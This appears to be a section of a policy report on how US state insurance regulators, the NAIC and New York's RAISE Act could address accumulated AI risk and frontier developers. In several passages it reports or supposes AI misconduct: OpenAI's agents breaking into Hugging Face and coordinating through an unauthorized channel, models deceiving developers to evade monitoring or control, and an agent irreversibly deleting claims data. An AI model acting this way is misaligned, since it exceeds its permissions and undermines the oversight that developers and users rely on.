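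Even a charge that followed the hurricane method might not account for the worst AI losses, because that method uses the loss an insurer should expect to exceed only once in 100 years. Suppose that in the earlier example 90 percent of expected losses came from unrelated accidents, and the other 10 percent from a shared failure with a 1-in-1,000 chance of costing $10 billion. The 1-in-100-year loss would be only about $113 million, so the charge would barely reflect the $10 billion failure.

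Disclosure rules are slightly more developed for cyber than for AI. Insurers file an annual supplement with the NAIC on their cyber policies, premiums and losses, but it doesn't show which customers depend on the same cloud company. In July 2026 *Underwriting the Agent Economy* urged the NAIC to require a similar supplement for AI. The proposed supplement would count only policies that explicitly cover AI. It would leave out silent AI, the exposure under policies that don't mention AI, which is far larger according to the report.

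### How much silent AI insurers carry

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives the most widely quoted estimate, that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. Trout led the report at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), with co-authors from insurers, AI developers and research groups. The report takes the figure from a 2026 fact sheet by the insurance broker Aon and does not explain the calculation. Three of the co-authors are Aon employees.

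The figure is plausible but less informative than it sounds. Specialist AI policies are new and have low limits, so almost any estimate would put most of the exposure in older policies. The share also doesn't measure the amount of exposure. If insurers had $95 billion of silent exposure and $5 billion of affirmative cover, the silent share would be 95 percent. If exclusions then removed $50 billion of the silent exposure, the share would still be 90 percent.

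AIUC and Aon stand to earn more when businesses buy AI insurance. Some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani replied that uncertainty about legal liability has held back AI use at larger companies. His claim may be true, but it doesn't support the 90 percent figure.

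There is better evidence that insurers know little about their exposure. Nearly half of the underwriters in a Lloyd's market survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different questions of different groups, so the gap is only suggestive. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that one in five insurance professionals in a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher said their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI.

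Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI* suggests that these losses could appear as more frequent claims, rather than a single disaster, in types of insurance where insurers are already struggling to set aside enough money. The formula's reserve charge would then matter more than any new catastrophe charge, and a stress test built around one large failure would miss the problem.

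### CyberCube's scenarios

CyberCube sells risk models to cyber insurers. Its paper *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, divides possible AI disasters into six "event families" and lists real cases for each.

| Event family | What goes wrong | A real case |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The way a developer built or trained the model breaks the law | Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement |
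| Output generation failure | A person acts on bad information from AI | Deloitte Australia partly refunded a government report with invented citations |
| Automated decision failure | An AI system makes a harmful decision itself | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face |
| Physical perils | A bad decision injures people or damages property | A jury award of $243 million against Tesla over a fatal crash |
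| Adversarial exploitation | Attackers use AI or manipulate it | An attacker used AI to get into more than 600 firewall devices in at least 55 countries |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | A model or something it depends on fails or becomes unavailable | The US government forced the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 |

Supply chain failure is the clearest accumulation risk, because it could affect every user of a model at once. The Fable 5 case was a mild example. The model had been available for only three days, so few businesses could have depended on it yet, and Anthropic restored it on July 1. Suddenly withdrawing an older model could be much more disruptive.

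The paper gives no probabilities or loss estimates for any of the six families, so a regulator could not calculate a capital charge from it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* does give a figure of about $100 billion in direct damage from a severe AI disaster, but as a scenario, not a forecast. It calls for future scenarios to define the event precisely, estimate losses at the 1-in-100 or 1-in-250-year level, and show how those losses would spread between policies.

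Laux and colleagues better explain why insurers can't yet answer such questions. An outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but can't easily show what for. A law firm that drafts emails with a model could look the same as one that uses it to file court documents. Questionnaires help, but the answers soon go out of date. Laux and colleagues conclude that insurers will need to observe customers from the inside more often, with their consent.

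### What an AI capital charge would change

Regulators could introduce a charge without waiting for every legislature to act. Wisconsin's state code, for example, allows the commissioner to approve in writing the NAIC's later changes to the formula.

An insurer facing the capital charge could raise more capital, increase premiums, buy reinsurance, or cover less AI risk. It would have a reason to study its customers' models only if better information could lower the charge. A charge set at a flat percentage of AI premiums would apply the same rate to careful and reckless developers. It would also miss silent AI exposure, because policies that don't mention AI have no separately recorded AI premium.

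Regulators could base the charge on how much an insurer might lose if one provider failed. In the earlier example, suppose 6,000 customers use one provider and 2,000 use each of two others. The largest failure would cost the insurer $6 billion. Spreading the customers evenly would reduce that loss to about $3.3 billion, so the insurer would have a reason to ask which models its customers use and to favor customers who use less popular ones.

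This would make the insurer safer, but not necessarily the models. It would shift business from the most popular provider to less widely used rivals, even if the popular provider had the best security and the rivals were careless. To reward safety as well, the charge would have to be based on a credible estimate of how likely each provider was to fail, which neither insurers nor regulators have.

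### What a required stress test would change

A stress test could be more useful than a capital charge because it can begin with questions that insurers can't yet answer. A commissioner might specify a scenario in which a flawed update to a leading model causes AI agents to send wrong payments for three days before anyone notices. Each insurer would have to estimate its losses under every type of policy it sells and explain how it reached the figure. To do that, it would need to find out which customers used the model, what they allowed it to do and whether they could switch it off.

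New York set a precedent in 2021, when its cyber insurance framework advised insurers to test themselves against realistic cyber disasters and track the losses across different kinds of policies. A commissioner could request a similar test for AI losses under existing solvency powers, most easily as part of the insurer's Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA). The results would probably be confidential, so deployers and the public would not learn which models worried insurers most.

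An insurer could most easily improve its stress test result by excluding the loss from coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of upstream model providers for now. An insurer that did so could report almost no loss from a flawed model update without learning anything about the model.

A regulator could make this harder by asking for results both with and without the exclusions. This would be prudent anyway, since courts don't always enforce exclusions as insurers expect. For example, New Jersey courts refused to apply a war exclusion to Merck's claim over the NotPetya cyberattack. An exclusion for model failures could be even harder to apply, because without detailed logs it may be impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's own software caused the loss.

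### Whether the pressure would reach developers

On their own, capital charges and stress tests would mostly reduce coverage, because they apply to insurers, who can meet them by taking on less risk. An AI developer would notice only if insurers asked it for information or if its customers lost coverage and complained.

Developers might cooperate with requests for information if doing so helped their customers get insurance. They already hold data on which version of a model a business uses, which tools its agents can operate and how often safety filters block a request. But most of this data describes the customer's behavior, and a stress test gives the insurer no right to inspect the developer's own systems.

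The best case for stress testing is an insurer that covers both a developer and many of its customers. Suppose it has a $300 million policy with the developer and 2,000 policies of $1 million each with businesses that use the developer's models. Looking at the developer's policy alone, the insurer might decide that a detailed inspection wasn't worth the cost. A stress test would show that one failure could cost the insurer $2.3 billion. The insurer could then require an inspection as a condition of the developer's policy, but it could also drop the developer and exclude AI from the other 2,000 policies.

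Rules that limit accumulation can also weaken an insurer's reason to prevent the disaster. An insurer with $10 billion at stake and a 1 percent yearly chance of losing it would save $50 million a year on average by halving that chance, so it could justify a $20 million safety program. If ten insurers each took a tenth of the exposure, each would save only $5 million and none would pay for the program alone.

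That argument works only if the single insurer has $10 billion to lose. With $1 billion of capital, it could not pay the other $9 billion and would save only about $5 million a year. Capital rules therefore have to keep the exposure within what insurers can pay, and insurers have to share the cost of prevention. Ten of them could fund the $20 million program for $2 million each, as car insurers jointly fund crash tests, but a solvency rule alone does not require this.

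## How far the NAIC can bring the states into line

A commissioner who requires an AI stress test or refuses a blanket exclusion acts for only one state. Insurers can respond by selling less there, or by using the exclusion everywhere else. The NAIC can reduce this problem by drafting common rules, but it has to persuade the states to adopt them, and its success has varied widely with the kind of rule.

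### How a model law is made

An NAIC committee that wants to write a model law first asks the association's Executive Committee for permission. The requesting committee has to show that the subject needs a national standard and that commissioners will work to get the law enacted. A working group then publishes a draft for comment and revises it, often several times. The NAIC allows a year for drafting, though committees can ask for more time. The parent committee and then the full membership must each approve the text by a two-thirds vote.

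After the NAIC adopts a model law, a legislator in each state has to introduce it as a bill, and lobbyists who lost the argument at the NAIC can try again. The legislature can change the text or ignore it, and a few legislatures, including Texas's, normally meet only every other year. The NAIC hopes that most states will enact a model law within three years.

A model law released for comment in August 2026 offers states a framework for grants that help owners protect their homes, but states would not have to adopt it, according to *NAIC Advances Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting* (2026).

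### Why states adopt solvency rules

The NAIC has more influence over solvency regulation because it accredits state insurance departments. Reviewers visit each department about every five years and check that the state has laws substantially similar to certain NAIC models, most of which concern insurers' finances. Other states accept an accredited department's financial examinations of the insurers based in its state. If a state lost its accreditation, its insurers could face a separate examination in every state where they do business, so they have good reason to lobby their legislature for the required laws.

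The committee meets in private to judge whether a state complies. The agenda in the NAIC's *2026 Fall National Meeting* (2026) set aside two and a half hours for a regulator-only session of the committee.

Accreditation has worked well in getting states to adopt the NAIC's model laws. The NAIC adopted its model law on the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) in 2012 and made it an accreditation standard from 2018, and every state now has a version. In 2019 it revised its model law on reinsurance. States had until September 2022 to enact the changes or risk losing their accreditation and facing federal preemption, and they met the deadline.

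This is the NAIC's best route to a national AI stress test. It might not need a new law, because the ORSA model act requires insurers to follow an NAIC guidance manual, and changes to the manual take effect the next January. The NAIC could therefore add a question about how many of an insurer's customers depend on the same AI model, and it could apply to large insurers across the country within about a year. A rule that insurers must make AI developers safer would be much harder to present as a solvency standard.

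### The data security model law

The NAIC's Insurance Data Security Model Law shows what happens when the NAIC does not make a model law an accreditation standard. The NAIC adopted it in October 2017, after thieves stole the records of nearly 79 million people from the health insurer Anthem. The law requires insurers, agents and other license holders to keep a written security program, investigate breaches and report serious ones to the commissioner within 72 hours.

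That same month the US Treasury recommended that Congress step in if the states did not have uniform rules within five years. When the five years ended, fewer than half the states had enacted the model, and Congress had not stepped in. By April 2026, eight and a half years after adoption, 28 jurisdictions had passed versions of the model's section on reporting breaches, according to the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026).

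The states' versions of the model law differ. Michigan gives companies ten business days to report a breach instead of the model's 72 hours. Ohio exempts license holders with fewer than twenty employees from the security program, compared with fewer than ten in the model. Ohio also adds a defense against some lawsuits over stolen data for companies that comply.

The NAIC wants to build an online portal where an insurer could report a breach on one form that satisfies every state. Mayer Brown's *US NAIC Spring 2026 National Meeting Highlights* (2026) describes the portal as the last of three steps to align the states, after a response plan and an enforcement guide. Michael Peterson, a Virginia regulator, argued that the portal could also persuade the remaining states to adopt the law, because adopting the two together would reduce the burden on insurers. After the NAIC had a cybersecurity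 incident in the summer of 2026, Michael Yaworsky, the Florida commissioner who chairs the committee, asked for a security review of the project before it goes any further.

The model law binds only license holders, who must choose their outside suppliers carefully and require them to protect customers' data. If an insurer runs claims files through a frontier developer's model, the developer is one of these suppliers, and the insurer must require suitable safeguards from it. These safeguards concern the insurer's data and would not cover how the developer tests a new model or guards it against theft.

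### The AI bulletin and the states that went their own way

The NAIC chose to address AI with a bulletin, which a commissioner can issue without the legislature. Its members adopted the bulletin in December 2023. It tells insurers to have a written program for governing their AI and describes what an examiner may ask to see. It also suggests that insurers' contracts with AI suppliers include, where available, a right to audit and a promise to cooperate with regulators, though frontier developers have enough bargaining power to refuse these terms.

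By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin (NAIC, 2026). Twenty of the states and the District adopted it in 2024, four states did in 2025, and none did in the first four months of 2026. This suggests that most states willing to act on their own authority have probably done so.

| NAIC text | Adopted by the NAIC | Needs the legislature | Accreditation standard | States using it |
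|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own Risk and Solvency Assessment | 2012 | Yes | Yes | All 50 |
| Insurance Data Security Model Law | 2017 | Yes | No | 28 jurisdictions by April 2026 |
| AI bulletin | 2023 | No | No | 24 states and DC by May 2026 |

The NAIC lists California, Colorado, New York and Texas separately because they have their own rules or guidance. Texas issued its bulletin in 2020 and California in 2022, before the NAIC had one. New York sent insurers a circular letter in July 2024. Colorado went furthest, with a binding regulation that took effect in November 2023. It requires life insurers that use outside consumer data to set up a governance and risk management framework. The state amended the regulation in 2025.

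Twenty-two states have neither the bulletin nor an equivalent on the NAIC's list. Florida is one of them, although its commissioner chairs the NAIC committee responsible for AI.

### A questionnaire tested in twelve states

A bulletin is of little use if examiners don't know what to ask. The NAIC therefore wrote the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of optional questions for insurers. A draft in NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluations* has four parts:

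- how many AI models the insurer uses in each part of its business, and how many complaints they have caused
- who governs them, and whether the insurer considers them in its ORSA
- details of each high-risk model, including the name of any outside vendor
- the data behind the models

The insurer decides for itself which of its models are high-risk. An examiner can ask how it decided, but an insurer that wanted to avoid questions could label very few models high-risk.

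Twelve states began testing the tool in March 2026. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* names them as California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it to insurers as a separate questionnaire. Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that ten insurers were expected to take part and that trade groups were heavily critical.

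The pilot was due to end in September. By August the working group had renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, to make clear that it is neither a certification nor a rating. Regulators planned two more rounds of comment and then a vote at the NAIC's fall meeting, scheduled for November 14–17 in Dallas. They also hoped to have a separate framework for AI vendors ready by then. It is not clear whether they adopted either text.

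Some early evidence suggests that the pilot's questions reach insurers' vendors. Mayer Brown reports that panelists at the NAIC's spring meeting said insurers in the pilot had started to press vendors for information about how they govern their AI, and that vendors seemed more willing to give it. These were only the panelists' impressions, from the pilot's first month. A small vendor that depends on insurance customers also has much more reason to answer than OpenAI or Google.

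The tool has no questions about which AI companies an insurer covers or how the insurer judged the risk. But according to the NAIC's (2026) account of the pilot, each state was free to add questions, so any of the twelve could have asked about this on its own.

### What AI vendors would have to disclose

The NAIC's framework for third-party data and model vendors is its only project that would deal with AI suppliers directly. Regulators want it because insurers often can't explain the models they buy, and the framework would let regulators ask the vendors. Michael McKenney of Pennsylvania said that insurers don't get to see their vendors' data or the details of the models.

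Regulators from Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Vermont wrote the first draft of the NAIC's framework for third-party data and model vendors (NAIC 2025). Vendors would have had to register with a state before insurers there could use their products (Foley & Lardner, *NAIC Fall Meeting Update*). Carlton Fields' *NAIC's Third-Party Data and Model Vendors Regulatory Framework Strikes Some Sour Notes* lists other requirements that vendors were likely to dislike, such as yearly attestations and notice of material changes. The regulators acknowledged in the draft that they would have only "limited regulatory jurisdiction" over vendors (NAIC 2025).

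The July 2026 version asks for much less.

| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of insurance | All | Property and casualty |
| Uses of AI | Anything with a direct effect on consumers, including claims and fraud detection | Pricing and underwriting |
| Registration | Required by the state before insurers could use the product | Voluntary, in one registry run by the NAIC |
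| Yearly attestation | Yes | Yes |

A registered vendor would have to document its model's purpose, assumptions and input data, where the model is unreliable, and how the vendor validated it. Regulators could also ask for the results of any bias tests, along with change logs and audit trails, according to the NAIC (2026). The registry would show them which insurers had bought which products. Regulators could request only the documents they need to judge an insurer's rates or underwriting rules. Insurers would stay responsible for how they use the models.

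Eleven organizations sent comments on the July draft. The insurers' association APCIA doubted that the registry would really be voluntary, because the draft would let a regulator stop every insurer in the state from using a vendor's models. ZestyAI, which sells property risk scores, supported a single registry but wanted written notice and time to fix a problem before any such ban. It also objected that none of its officers could attest that its scores complied with the law in every state, since insurers decide how to use them. Wanchin Chou of Connecticut answered that vendors have far more staff than regulators and should attest to what they build. Chou agreed that insurers are responsible for their own part. A vendor could reasonably attest to the product while the insurer attests to its use.

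### Whether a frontier developer would have to register

Frontier AI developers probably do not count as pricing-model vendors in most cases. A vendor is anyone other than the insurer who develops, maintains or distributes a pricing model for use in ratemaking. Jason Lapham, the Colorado deputy commissioner who leads the vendor working group, described a pricing model as a simplified picture of how losses, expenses and risk factors relate, which insurers use to set rates. Claude and GPT-6.2 Astra are not models of that kind, even if an insurer can use them to answer questions about a roof.

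If a vendor built a property risk score that used a frontier model to read inspection reports, the vendor would be the one to register. It might have to disclose which frontier model it used and what the model's weaknesses were, but it could only pass on what the developer had told it. If an insurer built the same tool for itself, there might be no outside vendor to register. The frontier developer would most clearly fall within the definition if it sold its own product for setting insurance prices.

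A developer whose model sorts insurance claims might have fallen under the working group's broad definition of "third party", but the narrower July draft leaves claims out. Lapham says claims and other uses could come back in later phases. In March regulators were still deciding between a framework and a model law, and by July they had chosen a voluntary registry.

Even a registered developer would mostly have to answer questions about insurance. Bias tests can show whether a model overcharges some homeowners, but not whether it can escape a test environment. Change logs would be more useful, because an insurer needs to know when a model it relies on has changed, but they would miss some increases in risk. In August, Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best told regulators about tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which frontier models attempted multi-step cyberattacks. Raising the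 computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved their performance by 59 percent, with no retraining. A developer's change log would not record this improvement, even though it made the models more dangerous in use.

Other NAIC groups have begun to look at these dangers. The cybersecurity working group plans to hold meetings on how frontier models affect cyber risk. At the August session with AM Best, Nevada's Gennady Stolyarov asked whether insurers prepare for an AI agent that irreversibly deletes all of a company's claims data. Both are still discussions, and neither would place a duty on developers.

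### The argument over further rules

Regulators disagree about whether to go beyond bulletins and questionnaires. At a meeting in the fall of 2025, Colorado's Michael Conway called for model laws or regulations on AI and warned that other state and federal agencies would otherwise step in. Iowa's Doug Ommen said that further rules "may be premature" because regulators first needed to learn how insurers use AI (Hilton, 2025, *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*). Peter Kochenburger, a law professor who represents consumers at the NAIC, replied that anyone could make that argument indefinitely about a technology that changes so fast.

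Kochenburger is right that waiting could go on indefinitely. But Ommen had a practical plan for learning more, since the questionnaire was about to go into testing, and a law written in 2023 would have done little to address AI agents. The two sides are closer to agreement on vendors than on insurers. In August 2026 Ommen complained that vendors in Iowa file as "advisory organizations", a legal category that doesn't fit them, and said the alternatives were to remove them from it or find something better.

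Some of the pressure comes from Washington. Pennsylvania's Michael Humphreys said in March 2025 that if states wanted to keep arguing against federal rules, "we had better start doing something" (Hilton (2025), in *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules*). The NAIC also has competition from the National Council of Insurance Legislators, which introduced a model act in 2025 that would require a qualified person to make every decision to deny a claim. Insurers' trade associations oppose the act, which is based on a bill that failed in Florida.

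More agreement among commissioners would not give them new legal authority. In August, at a session on privacy rules, Rhode Island's Elizabeth Kelleher Dwyer asked how the group could impose direct requirements on outside suppliers when regulators have no power over them. Wes Bissett, who represents independent insurance agents, answered that legislatures could give that power to attorneys general or insurance departments. Applying such requirements to frontier developers would therefore take a vote by each state's legislature, as with any model law.

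### A working group on AI exclusions

CSIS proposes that federal and state officials form a working group to agree on how broad AI exclusions should be. The idea has a good precedent in the response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, after which insurers rushed to exclude terrorism. By that December the NAIC's members had agreed to recommend a narrower ISO exclusion. It excluded nuclear, biological and chemical attacks of any size, but other attacks only if they caused more than $25 million in insured losses across the industry, or killed or seriously injured at least 50 people. About 45 states approved it within a few months, but California and New York did not.

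A similar threshold could work for AI. A contractor who relied on a faulty AI estimate would keep the usual cover, while an insurer could refuse claims from a model failure that hit thousands of businesses at once. This would protect insurers from accumulated losses and still give them a reason to care about ordinary accidents, but it would not help the victims of the largest ones.

The group would start later than the states did in 2001, when they acted before most of the exclusions were in use. More than 2,000 AI exclusions were already in force by July 2026, so the exclusions Verisk is preparing for AI agents are the better target, if it has not already filed them.

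The NAIC also probably does not need federal officials to help it agree on wording, since it did so in about three months in 2001. They would be more useful as advisers on the technology, because the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models and few insurance departments have anyone who could. Commissioners would still decide for themselves, so a large state could again refuse to go along.

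### Whether one large state could lead

The data security law suggests that a single state can lead. New York's cybersecurity regulation took effect about seven months before the NAIC adopted its model, and under a drafting note to the model, companies that comply with New York's rules are meant to satisfy the model as well. A national insurer is also unlikely to run a separate, weaker security system for other states.

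Policy wording is easier to vary by state. Insurers already file forms and attach endorsements state by state, so if California insisted on a narrow AI exclusion, an insurer could use it there and a broad one in Nevada. Many life insurers have even set up a separate New York subsidiary, because New York has long expected life insurers licensed there to follow the substance of some of its rules in other states too.

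An insurer's home state is its main solvency regulator, and that state need not be large. Travelers' main insurance company is based in Connecticut and Berkshire Hathaway's National Indemnity in Nebraska. Either state's commissioner could ask for an AI stress test covering the insurer's business nationwide. Connecticut already appears willing to act without the NAIC. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, December 4, 2026) reports that the state wants insurers to keep testing their AI and to be able to stop it when it takes unauthorized actions.

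California has a different opportunity because its insurance department is asking about vendors. The department's workshop on December 15 will cover insurers' responsibility for technology that others supply, and insurers have until December 30 to answer its survey, according to Insurance Journal. Suppose the department later required insurers to get advance notice whenever a supplier changed a model they use for underwriting. A frontier developer could refuse and lose some insurance customers in California. But if it agreed, it would have little reason to withhold the notice from customers in other states, since it generally sells all its customers the same model.

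## New York's insurance regulator as a direct supervisor of AI developers

From January 1, 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will place duties directly on AI developers, whether or not they buy insurance or sell anything to an insurer. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS) will administer the act and report to the superintendent of financial services, who is also New York's insurance commissioner.

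Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original bill on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she had complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 replaced the whole text with one much closer to California's SB 53. Some published summaries still describe the older version, such as one by the law firm Jones Walker that lists a ban on retaliating against whistleblowers, which the final text does not contain.

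### Which developers the act covers

The amended text published by the New York State Senate defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

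The revenue test covers any AI laboratory that belongs to a big technology company, but not a startup that has raised billions of dollars and sold very little. That startup would still have to publish a basic report when it released a model and report serious incidents, but it would not have to register or publish a safety framework. The act's civil penalties for hiding an incident also apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law but face no civil penalty under the act itself.

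The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It clearly covers a chatbot sold nationwide. Its application to an unreleased model is less certain, because a developer that trained and tested the model entirely in other states could argue that the act does not apply. This gap could be serious because, as Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, developers often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. However, the act covers development "in part" in the state, so it might apply if even a few engineers worked on the model from a New York office.

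### What developers have to do

| Duty | Who owes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| File a disclosure statement | Large developers | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, then every two years or after a material change |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review at least once a year; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | By the time a new or substantially modified model is released |
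| Send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours |

The disclosure statement is New York's form of registration. It lists the developer's names, addresses, contacts and owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more, while a publicly traded one must list only holders of 50 percent or more and will often have none. The office decides the statement's form and can ask for other information. The act gives the office no grounds for rejecting a complete statement, so filing one is not the same as applying for a license.

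The safety framework, which the act calls a frontier AI framework, must explain in detail how the developer identifies and reduces catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

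The framework must cover, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight. A liability insurer would have trouble investigating these subjects by itself. But the developer sets its own thresholds and precautions, and the office cannot reject a framework for being too weak. Since the developer must comply with what it writes, it also has some reason to make few promises or keep them vague.

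Large developers must summarize their risk assessments and the results in each transparency report. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An underwriter could therefore trust a published framework somewhat more than ordinary marketing material.

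### Which incidents a developer must report

The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The initial report needs to give only the date, a plain description of the incident, the reason it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

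Few events will qualify. Theft of a model, or loss of control over one, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts, which can include more than $1 billion of property damage with nobody hurt. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

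If the act had been in force in July 2026, OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in caused no known injuries and no reported damage on the scale of $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. According to Narayan, the AI agents coordinated through a communication channel they were not supposed to have. The test measured hacking ability, so the exception for tests that provoke deception might not have applied. But OpenAI could have argued that the agents exploited a hole in its controls without deceiving anyone, and that the episode did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

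The definition leaves out many near misses, which matter a great deal for a risk with almost no claims history. The three-month summaries could fill some of the gap because they cover internal use, but they include only what the developer has chosen to assess.

### Whether the act requires independent audits

New York's law does not require developers to hire an outside auditor, although some accounts suggest that it does. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes large developers as having to "implement, document, and audit" their safety measures. The final text mentions outside assessors in two places. The framework must describe how the developer handles the use of third parties to assess risks and precautions, and the transparency report must summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Neither provision requires an audit, and the second makes most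 sense if a developer can report that no third-party evaluators were involved.

A developer can still bind itself through its own framework. If the framework promises that outside experts will test each new model before release, skipping the test would violate the framework, and the state could seek a penalty. The developer could drop the promise for future models, but it would have to publish and justify the change.

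A bill called the RAISE Act 2.0 would add an audit in which state-licensed "frontier examiners" evaluate AI developers' safety practices and risk assessments. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced it at the end of October, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that outside researchers who looked into the Hugging Face incident got limited access to company information and only a few days to review it.

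The bill would also cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, including startups with no sales. New York's two-year legislative session ends this month, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January.

### What the office can do without the attorney general

The office can write rules to carry out the act, and can add reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. The act's examples include copies of developers' frameworks and information about what happened after an incident. The office can also accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's if it is at least as strict. Developers that choose the federal standard must send the office copies of their reports.

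Large developers will pay the cost of running the office, which DFS will divide among them in "pro rata shares". The act doesn't specify the basis for these shares, which could be revenue, the number of models or something else.

The office has limited power to request information from developers. It can set the contents of the disclosure statement and create regular reporting duties by rule, and each developer must name a contact to receive the office's inquiries. But the article does not expressly authorize the office to subpoena a developer's records, enter its premises or test its models. DFS's general investigative powers might allow some of these steps, though the article does not mention them.

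After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. A developer that failed to file for a full year could be fined $365,000. The office can also collect any unpaid share of the costs.

The attorney general enforces the larger penalties. She can sue a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer with just over $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours, so bad publicity, or the effect of a proven violation on other lawsuits, would probably matter more to it than the fine.

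Injured people cannot sue for a violation of the act, but the act doesn't change their existing legal rights. Someone harmed by a model could sue the developer for negligence and point out that it had ignored its published framework. The developer's liability insurer would then have a financial reason to check whether the developer was following that framework.

The current act gives neither the office nor the attorney general an express power to stop a dangerous training run or release. Under the RAISE Act 2.0, the office could limit the computing power a developer uses for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, and the attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities. Hochul has said that the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul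 announces*). The office could probably make developers report whether they have a kill switch, but requiring one would be harder because the current act does not prescribe any particular technical safeguard.

### How far the office has got

The office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). On September 21, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, who will oversee the rollout of the act. Gilman is a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company.

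DIGIT opened its registration portal in November, and large developers have until January 1 to register. On November 17 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Her office had already publicized an online portal where tech workers can report dangerous AI development, which may partly make up for the act's lack of a whistleblower section.

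DFS does not appear to have published any draft rules for developers. The section authorizing them takes effect only on January 1 (New York State Senate, *Rulemaking authority*, 2026), which may be one reason. New York agencies normally allow 60 days for public comment on a proposed rule, so developers will probably work from the statute alone for at least the first few months.

The state is also building technical expertise outside DFS. On November 10, Hochul launched a research center at Binghamton University that will bring together more than 80 scientists to test advanced AI systems and safety frameworks (SUNY, *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute*, 2026). The center's findings could help a small office judge what developers tell it. But the RAISE Act gives the center no right of access to unreleased models, so it would need developers' cooperation to test them.

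### Why the legislature chose DFS

The act's operative text gives no reason for putting the office in DFS. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a passage of Governor Hochul's approval memo in which she promised a new office to receive reports and "help facilitate transparency and safety" but did not explain where it would go.

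There are plausible practical reasons for placing the office in DFS. Jones Walker points to the department's reputation for enforcing its cybersecurity rules, which also require companies to report incidents within 72 hours. DFS is used to handling confidential information from powerful companies, and it already charges the industries it supervises for the cost of supervision. None of this shows that legislators wanted to use insurance to influence AI developers. The act never mentions insurance policies, and it would work in much the same way if the office were in another department.

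### The letters to banks and insurers

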